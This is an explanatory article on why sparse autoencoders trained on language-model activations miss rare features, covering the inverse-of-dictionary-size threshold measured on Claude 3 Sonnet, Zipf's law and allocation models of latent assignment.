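# Why Sparse Autoencoders Miss Rare Features

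## What is a sparse dictionary, and what makes a feature rare?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It breaks that activity into many separate parts, only a few of which are active at any moment. The full list of parts is called the dictionary. The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what goes on inside trained networks.

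In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million units on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One unit responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, another to Rwanda. But the dictionaries missed some concepts, and rarer concepts were more likely to be missing. A concept was likely to have its own unit only once the number of working units passed roughly the inverse of the concept's frequency in text. This is partly because of how an SAE works and partly because some concepts appear in text far more often than others.

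### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a vector called an activation, which often has thousands of entries. A feature is a property that the model represents in its activations, such as "this text is in French" or "this passage mentions a dog".

Most work on SAEs assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. This is the linear representation hypothesis. It may not hold for every feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) considers features that spread over a many-dimensional surface instead of lying along one line.

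A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. This is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in small artificial networks. The networks stored more features than they had dimensions when the features were sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. When features were dense, the networks gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and left out the rest.

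*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a simple example in which two features share a single number. Feature A adds 1 to the number when present and feature B subtracts 1, so a positive value means A and a negative value means B. Errors occur only when both are present, because they cancel to zero and both are missed. Suppose each feature occurs independently on 1% of tokens. Both then occur together on one token in 10,000, with two errors each time, so the average error is 0.0002 per token. Using the number for A alone and ignoring B would give an average error of 0.01, which is fifty times as high. If each feature occurred on half of all tokens, the two schemes would have the same average error.

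Rare features can share dimensions with little interference because they are seldom active together. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calculates how much randomly chosen directions overlap, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. Even with ten trillion features in 6,000 dimensions, a feature's overlap with its closest neighbour averages less than 0.1. This figure describes pairs of directions, and it does not show that any real network holds so many features, or that they could all be read back when many are active at once. Still, it gives no reason to expect a network to run out of directions before it represents its rare features.

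### The autoencoder

An SAE has two layers. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for an activation and $N$ for the number of units between the layers. These units are the latents, and $N$ is the dictionary size. The first layer, the encoder, computes how strongly each latent fires:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ detects, $b_i$ is an offset, and ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With a negative offset, the latent stays silent unless the activation points far enough along $\mathbf{w}_i$. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

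$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each latent adds its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ to the reconstruction, scaled by how strongly the latent fires, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector. If training goes well, the decoder directions line up with the directions of the network's features.

Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small:

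$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over training tokens. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is an L1 penalty on the total activity of the latents, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents on every token, and each would mean little. The penalty includes the length of the decoder direction, $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$, because training could otherwise lower it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $\mathbf{d}_i$ to match. Neither term measures whether a latent corresponds to a concept.

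Templeton and colleagues used this plain version. Other versions, such as TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, replace the L1 penalty with a rule on which latents may fire.

Many papers, including *Scaling Monosemanticity*, call the latents "features". It is safer to keep the two terms separate, as Shi and colleagues do, because researchers still have to show that a latent matches a feature of the network. Researchers also choose the dictionary size $N$ before training starts, so having 30 million latents is not evidence that the network has 30 million features. Several latents may cover one feature, and a feature may have no latent.

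L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, L0 was below 300 and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Some latents never seem to fire. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, about 65% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead, which left some 12 million alive. But a latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a better than one in three chance of not firing in a sample of that length, so a working detector of something very rare can be labeled dead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a version of this on artificial data, where a number of latents labeled dead did fire occasionally, but too rarely for the window they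 had set.

### Three kinds of frequency

Concepts, features and latents each have a frequency, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Concept frequency is the share of tokens in a text collection on which a nameable thing, such as a city or a chemical element, occurs. Anyone who has the text can estimate it. Templeton and colleagues estimated it by searching for the concept's name with a space on either side. This works better for words with one meaning than for "lead", which is a metal and also a verb. The search also misses sentences that discuss the metal without naming it.

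A feature's firing frequency, $p$, is the share of tokens on which the network represents the property. Nobody can count this in a real language model, because there is no list of the model's features. Firing frequency can exceed concept frequency, since a network may well represent Rwanda throughout a paragraph that names the country once. It is zero if the network never learned the concept.

Artificial data avoids this problem. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test bed, the "activations" are sums of known directions, 16,384 in all. The experimenters set how often each one fires, from 40% of samples for the most common to one in 2,000 for the rarest.

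A latent also has a firing frequency, the share of tokens on which $f_i$ is above zero, which can be measured by running the SAE. This can differ from the frequency of the matching feature, because a latent may miss the feature or fire without it. SynthSAEBench found such errors even in favourable conditions, with features that are straight directions by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent as a detector of its closest feature using F1, which equals 1 when the latent fires on all the right samples and no others. The best type of SAE averaged about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the right answers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the latents did not fully capture.

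### Zipf's law

Whichever frequency one counts, a few items tend to be very common and a great many very rare. For words the pattern has a name, Zipf's law. Sort the words of a large text from most to least frequent and call a word's place in the list its rank $r$. The frequency then falls roughly as

$$p_r \propto r^{-s}$$

with a rank exponent $s$ close to 1. The second word is about half as common as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as common. A larger $s$ means a steeper fall. The table gives the frequency of an item relative to that of the item at rank 1.

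| Rank | s = 0.5 | s = 1 (Zipf's law) | s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 16 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 63 billion |

If the most common item occurs on one token in 20, then under Zipf's law the millionth most common occurs on one token in 20 million.

The bottom row needs some defence, since no language has a billion words in use. Williams, Lessard and colleagues (2014), in *Zipf's law holds for phrases, not words*, found that Zipf's law holds for single words over only three or four factors of ten in rank. *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws* puts the exponent for very infrequent words above 2. But when Williams and colleagues randomly cut text from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Twitter and song lyrics into phrases of mixed length, the exponent stayed near 1 over seven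 to nine factors of ten. Phrases are probably the better guide to concepts, since many concepts have names like "Golden Gate Bridge", although random cutting also yields fragments such as "believed to have" that aren't concepts.

Zipf's law is an approximation even for word frequencies. Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf’s word frequency law in natural language*, points out that the usual graph estimates rank and frequency from the same text, so their errors are correlated and the curve looks smoother than it is. When he estimated them from separate halves of a corpus, he found systematic departures from the law at both ends of the curve, and the estimates were least reliable for rare words.

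Latents roughly follow the same pattern. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) counted how often latents fired in three dictionaries of about 16,000 to 65,000 latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. In the middle of the range, the exponent was between 1.0 and 1.2. Among the least active latents, the frequencies dropped faster than any power law predicts. The count covered only 100,000 tokens, too few to measure a latent that fires once in a million, so the small sample may explain part of the drop.

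In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a somewhat different curve for SAEs trained on models built for text search. A group of latents fires nearly everywhere, and the frequencies of the rest decline more gently than those of words. Both measurements describe the latents an SAE learned, not the network's own features, so theoretical work has to assume an exponent for those features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath let frequency fall as rank to the power $-(1+\alpha)$ with $\alpha$ above zero, so $s = 1 + \alpha$ is always greater than 1. For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose an exponent of 0.5.

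The choice of $s$ determines the combined frequency of the rare items. At $s = 1$, the items between rank one million and rank one billion have the same combined frequency as those between rank one thousand and rank one million, because there are a thousand times as many of them and each is a thousand times rarer. At $s = 1.2$, the rarer group has only a quarter of the combined frequency of the more common one.

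### How often does a typical latent fire?

L0 and the dictionary size together fix the average firing frequency. On any one token, the number of active latents is a sum with a 1 for each latent that fires and a 0 for each that does not. Averaging over tokens turns each of those terms into the latent's firing frequency, so

$$L0 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i = \frac{L0}{N}$$

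With an L0 of 100 and a million latents, the average latent fires on 100/1,000,000 of tokens, or one in 10,000. Dead latents count towards $N$ and lower the average. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has an L0 of at most 300 and 12 million live latents, so the average live latent fires on no more than one token in 40,000.

Firing frequencies vary widely around this average. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies latents that fire on more than one token in ten, which would be over a thousand times the average in the million-latent example. Few latents can fire this often because the frequencies must add up to 100, but each one that does uses as much of that total as a thousand average latents would.

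Suppose the firing frequencies in that example follow Zipf's law with $s = 1$, except that no frequency can exceed 1. For the frequencies to sum to 100, the latent at rank $r$ must fire on a share of about $7.9/r$ of tokens. The median latent then fires once in 63,000 tokens, and about 92% of latents fire less often than the average. The least active latent fires about once in 127,000 tokens, which is still nearly 8,000 times as often as a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

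## How large must a dictionary be before a concept gets its own latent?

Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept has to be before a dictionary of a given size is likely to contain a dedicated latent for it, meaning a latent whose activity specifically indicates that concept. They wanted to know, for example, whether every major city in the world has one. Because 34 million latents were too many to read through, they started from a list of concepts and looked for a latent for each.

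### The search

For each concept, the researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt ending in its name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and kept the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to. A human rater counted a latent as representing the concept if the explanation gave the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent detects. An explanation that mentioned "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, while one that said "especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass, though most cases were clearer than this.

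The concepts came from four categories, each with 100 to 200 concepts: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The researchers chose single words with few other common meanings and made sure some were common in text and others very rare. They estimated each word's frequency by searching for it in a text collection that stood in for the SAEs' training data.

### The threshold

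Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a latent, while those that appear rarely or never did not have one. The other categories followed the same pattern, and latents went from mostly missing to mostly present at a similar frequency in each. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts.

For each of three dictionaries, Templeton and colleagues found the frequency at which a concept becomes more than 50% likely to have a dedicated latent. In all three, this frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents.

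| Dictionary size (N) | Dead latents | Alive latents | Inverse of the alive count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

A vegetable whose name occurs once in 5 million tokens would therefore probably lack its own latent in the two smaller dictionaries but have one in the largest.

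The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many alive latents, and the threshold frequency fell by roughly the same factor. If the threshold had fallen in proportion to total size, the largest dictionary would have reached concepts almost three times as rare as it did.

The change from missing to present is gradual. On a logarithmic frequency scale, the chance of finding a latent rises in an S-shaped curve, so some concepts above the 50% point have no latent and some below it do. When the researchers rescaled each dictionary's frequencies by its number of alive latents, the three curves nearly coincided. Writing $c$ for the concept's frequency in text,

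$$P(\text{dedicated latent}) \approx g(c \cdot N_{\text{alive}})$$

where $g$ is the S-shaped curve, which reaches one half when $c \cdot N_{\text{alive}}$ is slightly below 1. A concept at one in a million thus has about the same chance in a dictionary with a million alive latents as a concept at one in ten million has in a dictionary with ten million.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them, yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. They took this as a sign that Claude has many more features than the SAE had found. They may well be right, but their inference depends on the middle layer, where they trained the SAEs, having a separate feature for each borough. Claude might represent some boroughs through a combination of more general features, or retrieve their names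 only in later layers.

### From 12 million latents to a billion

If the pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion alive latents, about 85 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of the latents were dead again, the full dictionary would need almost 3 billion, and possibly more, since the dead share had been rising with size. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the range anyone has measured, from three dictionaries whose alive counts differ by a factor of 11.

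Templeton and colleagues also concluded that training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Suppose a concept must appear some fixed number of times, $n$, before an SAE learns a latent for it. A concept with frequency $1/N$ appears about $T/N$ times in $T$ training tokens, so $T$ must be at least $nN$. If $n$ were 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, a billion latents would require a trillion tokens.

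Training compute rises even faster, because it is proportional to dictionary size times the amount of data. If both grow 85-fold, compute grows about 7,000-fold.

This is in some tension with how the researchers chose the size of their training runs. They ran experiments to find the dictionary size and training length that gave the lowest loss for a given compute budget. As the budget grew, the best dictionary size grew somewhat faster than the best training length, although they warn that this trend may change at higher budgets. An SAE sized this way sees fewer tokens per latent as it gets larger. If learning a concept takes a fixed number of sightings, the rarest concepts would be the most likely to go unlearned.

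The billion-latent estimate also assumes that additional latents keep going to new concepts. Some did in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart among the related latents of the smallest. But a single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven narrower ones in the largest. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* simulates a bad case, in which one very common feature is a many-dimensional surface that latents can cover ever more finely. An SAE with 100 million latents then found only 3 million features. It is unknown whether real SAEs behave this way.

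Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied. They expected that finding all the features in all layers would take much more computing than training Claude did. They considered this unworkable and called for much more efficient algorithms, including ones that can learn rare features from less data.

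Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, took the argument further two months later in "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The largest dictionary, which Olah counted as 13 million features, has latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah reasoned that each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places, so there should be at least a hundred times as many features, or well over a billion, each correspondingly rarer in text. Similarly, Claude can say who Olah is, but the SAEs were a long way from having a "Chris Olah" latent.

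Olah also raised the possibility that networks have features for particular pieces of memorised text, which could be both numerous and extremely rare. These might make up the vast majority of a network's features, even if they matter less because they seldom occur. Features below some frequency may be effectively impossible to find, so Olah compared them to dark matter, which astronomers know only by its influence on things they can see. Methods that are orders of magnitude more efficient could bring more of these features within reach, and Olah considered such methods possible but very uncertain.

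The estimate is rough, and Anthropic asked readers to treat these notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Like the argument from London's boroughs, the estimate counts things Claude can talk about, so it gives the number of features only if each of those things has its own feature.

### How firm is the threshold?

The study gives good support for a threshold proportional to $1/N_{\text{alive}}$ but weaker support for one equal to it, because the close agreement of the three curves is better evidence than the exact position of the 50% point. The search counted a word only when it had a space on either side, so it missed words followed by a comma or a full stop. If it found only half of all mentions, every concept would be twice as common as estimated, and the 50% point would lie near $2/N_{\text{alive}}$ instead of $1/N_{\text{alive}}$. All three curves would shift by the same amount,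 however, and would still coincide. The same would happen if Claude represented each concept on several tokens per mention.

The number of live latents is uncertain because some latents counted as dead may fire too rarely to show up in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary may therefore have more than 12 million live latents.

A person decided whether a latent was dedicated to a concept by reading a machine-generated explanation of the latent. Because the rule accepted a latent for part of a concept, a latent for one district of a city could presumably have counted for the whole city. The method could also have missed a dedicated latent that ranked sixth and so went unchecked, or one whose explanation was too vague to pass.

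Rare latents may be especially hard to explain because they fire on few examples of text. This could make rare concepts look missing when they are not. But this bias should affect all three dictionaries at about the same frequency, whereas the threshold moved with the number of alive latents.

A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that matches a concept by accident. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that, in SAEs for image models, matching scores rose with dictionary size even when the SAE was untrained. The Claude study limited this risk by considering only five latents per concept, regardless of dictionary size.

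A convincing automated explanation is also fairly weak evidence that training an SAE found a real feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two open language models while holding some of the SAEs' parameters at or near their random starting values. Automated explanations of these SAEs' latents scored 0.87 for fit, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. But accidental matches between latents and concepts would not obviously explain why common concepts do so much better than rare ones.

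Each concept also got only one prompt, so a latent that fires on "The physicist Richard Feynman" may still miss many other mentions of Feynman. Researchers at Anthropic later tried to measure how reliably four of the Claude latents fire when their concept is present. For each concept, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 snippets of text, about 20 million tokens. Even this search did not find enough text about the Golden Gate Bridge to test its latent.

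The study also covered only one model, one layer and one strength of the L1 penalty. Its concepts were all concrete things with one-word names, and it isn't clear that the threshold applies to concepts like sarcasm, whose frequency can't be estimated by searching for a word. The SAEs' training data also closely resembled Claude's, so a concept that was rare in one was usually rare in the other. A latent may therefore be missing because the SAE failed to learn the feature or because Claude never formed it.

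### Evidence from other models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the threshold measurement on another language model. Several later studies provide evidence about parts of the result. They support the general finding that common concepts get latents before rare ones more strongly than they support the inverse law.

Two studies give small-scale examples. A study of images found no dedicated latent for birds with purple underparts, a label that applies to very few photographs in its collection, and attributed this to the label's rarity. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) measured how many tokens of each frequency in physics papers had at least one latent that promotes them as output. An SAE tuned on selected physics text covered more of the rare tokens than one tuned on general web text.

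Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) ran the largest test so far in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They used 90 million texts to train SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. If SAEs learn features in order of frequency, the features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. They largely did. About 70% of the decoder directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a close match in each of the five larger sizes, and more common features were more likely to persist.

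Peng and colleagues also tested the dictionaries on texts labelled for cities, species and the first letters of words. For each label, they picked the latent that predicted it best and computed that latent's F1 score on new texts. Average scores generally rose with dictionary size and were highest at the two largest sizes. This test is more objective than a rater's reading of an explanation, but it did not measure how often a concept must occur before it is likely to have a latent, so it can't confirm or refute the inverse law.

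Peng and colleagues prove a different condition in the theory behind these experiments. Under certain assumptions, an SAE recovers a feature if its frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the features too rare to fit in the dictionary. When frequencies follow a power law with exponent $s = 1.2$, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the sixth root of the dictionary size $N$. In simulations, the SAEs recovered far more features than this, so the guarantee is best read as a lower limit.

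Peng and colleagues also argue that the L1 penalty on the Claude SAEs was too strong for dictionaries of that size. A strong penalty favours using few latents per token, which an SAE can do by merging a general feature with a specific one, such as San Francisco with Alcatraz. If they are right, the threshold in Claude could depend on the penalty as well as on the number of alive latents. Templeton and colleagues used the same penalty for all three dictionaries, so their results can't rule this out.

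Experiments on artificial data by Korznikov and colleagues allow a rough numerical check, because the true features and their frequencies are known. They created 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Frequencies ranged from 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. They trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 latents each. If SAEs could learn only features with frequencies above a sharp threshold of 1 in 3,200, they could learn about 54% of the features.

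TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input, recovered 43% of the features, while the other three types recovered 7 to 9%. All four recovered almost exclusively the most common features. If each SAE had found features strictly in order of frequency, the threshold would have been about 1 in 1,100 for TopK and about 1 in 35 for the others. Dead latents would raise the expected threshold, but the inverse law would give 1 in 35 only if about 35 of the 3,200 latents were alive.

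In a second version of the experiment, every feature was active on 1 in 160 inputs, 20 times the supposed threshold. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active latents across a batch of inputs instead of to each one, recovered 3 out of 3,200, and the remaining two types did about as badly. So a feature can be far more common than the inverse of the dictionary size and still go unlearned. The test is hard, however, because random directions overlap much more in 100 dimensions than in the thousands a large language model has.

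## Why does the threshold fall near the inverse of dictionary size?

An SAE divides a limited number of latents among a much larger number of features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (September 2025), Michaud, Gorton and McGrath ask which division gives the lowest loss. Brill had used the same mathematics in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) to explain why neural networks' errors shrink steadily as the networks grow.

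In the simplest case, the best allocation assigns one latent to each of the $N$ most frequent features. The threshold is then the frequency of the $N$-th most frequent feature. If frequencies follow Zipf's law, this threshold is inversely proportional to $N$.

### The allocation model

Suppose feature $i$ occurs on a share $p_i$ of tokens and has $n_i$ latents devoted to it. Write $L_i(n_i)$ for the average loss that the feature adds on a token where it occurs, counting both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The total loss is then

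$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

This formula depends on strong assumptions. Different features must lie in perpendicular directions. Each latent must fire only when one particular feature is present, and its decoder direction must stay within that feature's part of the space. The errors on different features are then perpendicular too, so their squares add up by Pythagoras' theorem. The penalty is already a sum over latents. Training must also find the best allocation.

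Real SAEs break all of these assumptions to some degree. Features in superposition overlap, and a latent can respond to more than one of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that when there are fewer latents than features, an SAE can lower its squared error by mixing several features into one latent. They recommend training an SAE with 4,096 latents on their 16,384 artificial features partly to expose this failure.

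Training can also miss the best allocation. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 16 latents on data made from 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, with three directions active at a time. TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.97 and plain SAEs 0.63, where 1 means that the dictionary matches every direction perfectly. The allocation model is therefore a guide to which allocation minimises the loss, and trained dictionaries may do worse.

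### One latent for each feature

Take the case where every feature is a single direction and always has strength 1. Without a latent, a feature adds a squared error of 1 each time it occurs. With one latent, the SAE can rebuild it exactly and pays only the penalty $\lambda$. A second latent for the same feature gains nothing. The first latent for feature $i$ therefore lowers the total loss by

$$p_i\,(1-\lambda)$$

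The factor $1-\lambda$ is the same for every feature, so how much a latent lowers the loss depends only on how often its feature occurs. If a dictionary has a latent for a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens but none for a feature that occurs once in a million, moving the latent to the more common feature would lower the loss. Once no such swap is possible, the $N$ latents cover only the $N$ most frequent features.

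The loss function has no built-in minimum frequency. A feature with a frequency of one in a million gets a latent if fewer than $N$ features are more common, and otherwise does not. Adding a million common features to the network would push a million rarer ones out of the dictionary, even though their frequencies had not changed.

Dead latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so $N$ here is the number of alive latents. This fits the measurement on Claude 3 Sonnet, where the threshold followed the alive count.

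### Stronger features come first

Features also differ in strength, and a short extension of the model covers this. Missing a feature of strength $a$ costs $a^2$ each time it occurs. If it has a latent, the SAE does best to rebuild it at slightly less than full strength, $a - \lambda/2$, because the penalty makes the last bit of accuracy too expensive. Working through the loss function, the latent lowers the total loss by

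$$p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2 \approx p\,a^2 \quad\text{when } \lambda \text{ is small}$$

A feature's priority for a latent then depends on its frequency times its squared strength. A feature that is twice as strong as another but occurs a quarter as often has the same priority. Giving a latent to a feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ does not lower the loss, however common the feature is.

Peter and Søgaard found something similar when they removed latents from trained SAEs. They ranked the latents, kept only the top ones and measured how well these reconstructed the activations. Ranking by average squared activation, which combines frequency and strength, beat ranking by frequency at every size they tried. The SAEs had already learned these latents, so the result is only indirect evidence about which features get latents.

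Differences in strength would turn a sharp frequency cutoff into a gradual one. Suppose most features have between half and twice the typical strength. The threshold frequency is a quarter of the typical value for features at twice the typical strength and four times the typical value for those at half, so the cutoffs spread over a factor of 16. Within that range, the chance that a concept has a latent rises smoothly with its frequency. If strengths vary as much among rare features as among common ones, the curve keeps its shape on a logarithmic scale and shifts towards rarer concepts as $N$ grows.

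Templeton and colleagues found curves like this. But mistakes by the human rater or errors in counting how often a concept occurs could also blur the cutoff.

### From rank to frequency

The model predicts which features get latents, but not how rare the last one is, which depends on how frequencies fall with rank. The calculation below is simple arithmetic that goes beyond what Michaud, Gorton and McGrath published.

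If the feature at rank $r$ has frequency $C r^{-s}$, where $C$ is a constant, then the threshold is the frequency at rank $N$:

$$p_N = C\,N^{-s}$$

This is an inverse law only when $s = 1$. With $C$ set to 1 for simplicity, the thresholds are:

| Alive latents (N) | s = 1 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 32 billion |

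Ten times as many latents reach features ten times as rare at $s = 1$ and 32 times as rare at $s = 1.5$. The range is wider at $s = 1.5$ because rarer features are spread more thinly along the frequency scale, so the same number of latents covers more of it.

Templeton and colleagues speculated that Zipf's law might explain their result. The numbers are consistent with this, since the threshold frequency fell about 11-fold as the number of alive latents rose by about the same factor. A Zipf exponent of 1.5 would have made the threshold fall more than 35-fold, and an exponent of 0.6 only about 4-fold.

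Measurements of how often latents fire give a wider range of exponents. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted an exponent of about 1.0 to SAEs for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, although the rarest latents fell below the curve. Peter and Søgaard's range of 1.0 to 1.2 is close. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath measured 0.74 and 0.57 in two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. These exponents describe latents, and the exponent for features may differ if several latents share a feature.

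### A limit that needs no power law

A weaker result holds whatever shape the frequencies have. Let $A$ be the average number of features active on a token, which equals the sum of all their frequencies. Sort the features from most to least frequent. Each of the first $N$ is at least as frequent as the $N$-th, so

$$N\,p_N \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \;\le\; A \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p_N \le \frac{A}{N}$$

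At least when all features are equally strong, the best allocation must give a latent to any feature more frequent than $A/N$. The threshold therefore has to fall at least as fast as $1/N$ as $N$ grows, because the frequencies of all features add up to a finite total.

The limit is loose. Nobody knows $A$ for Claude 3 Sonnet, but its SAEs had fewer than 300 active latents per token. If $A$ is 300, the limit for 12 million latents is one in 40,000, or 300 times $1/N$.

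If 12 million features follow Zipf's law with $s = 1$, no frequency exceeds 1, and an average of 300 features are active at a time, then $C$ is about 21. The threshold would then be $21/N$, or about one in 570,000, but the measured threshold was slightly below $1/N$.

The gap may exist because the measurement used concept frequency, while the model uses firing frequency. The two figures would agree if features fired on about twenty tokens for each mention of their concept, but this ratio is unknown and probably varies a lot between concepts. The model can therefore explain why the threshold scales roughly as $1/N$, but it does not predict a constant close to 1, which may be a coincidence.

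An exact inverse law also can't continue forever, because the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit while the number of features active on a token is finite. If the list of features is endless, their frequencies must eventually fall faster than Zipf's law predicts. But the sum grows so slowly that an 11-fold range of dictionary sizes would be far too narrow to show this.

### Features that can use many latents

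A second latent for the same feature becomes useful if the feature has more than one dimension, unlike in the cases so far, where it was worthless. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows several such features in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. The activations for days of the week form a loop, and those for colours lie on a curved surface on which hue runs in a circle. Researchers call such curves and surfaces feature manifolds.

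Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained small SAEs on the simplest example, points on a circle in two dimensions. SAEs with more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs, with one latent firing on each arc, a pattern called tiling. The total loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents grew, and could take dozens of latents to level off.

Tiling helps because it lowers the penalty. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild every point exactly. But rebuilding a point on the diagonal takes two of them at a strength of 0.71 each, for a total activity of 1.41, while a latent pointing straight at it would need a strength of only 1. Averaged over the circle, the total activity is 1.27 with four latents. If evenly spaced latents were combined ideally, it would be 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24.

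These gains soon become tiny, but they add up when the feature is common. If the circle occurs on one token in ten, an extra latent that saves a millionth of a unit of loss each time reduces average loss about as much as a latent for a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the ideal calculation gives the circle about 90 latents before a feature that rare becomes the better choice. A single circle therefore takes up only a tiny share of a dictionary with millions of latents.

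An SAE can use far more latents to represent a surface with more dimensions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath also trained SAEs on hollow spheres in higher dimensions. For some of these spheres, the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew to at least 10,000.

### When tiling takes over

To find out when this matters, suppose that every feature's loss falls as a power of the number of latents it has:

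$$L_i(n_i) = n_i^{-\beta}$$

A large $\beta$ means that a few latents remove nearly all of the loss. A small $\beta$ means that the loss keeps falling slowly for a very long time. One more latent for feature $i$ then saves about $\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. In the best allocation, this saving must be the same for every feature that has latents, since otherwise moving a latent would lower the loss. Solving for $n_i$ gives

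$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-s/(1+\beta)}$$

The outcome depends on whether $\beta$ is larger or smaller than $s - 1$:

- If $\beta > s - 1$, the number of latents per feature falls slowly with rank. The number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$, as in the simple case.
- If $\beta < s - 1$, the number falls so quickly that the most common features keep a fixed share of all latents, however large the dictionary becomes. The number of features found then grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/s}$.

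With $s = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, ten times as many latents find only five times as many features. If $s$ is 1 or less, tiling can't take over in this way, because $\beta$ is always positive.

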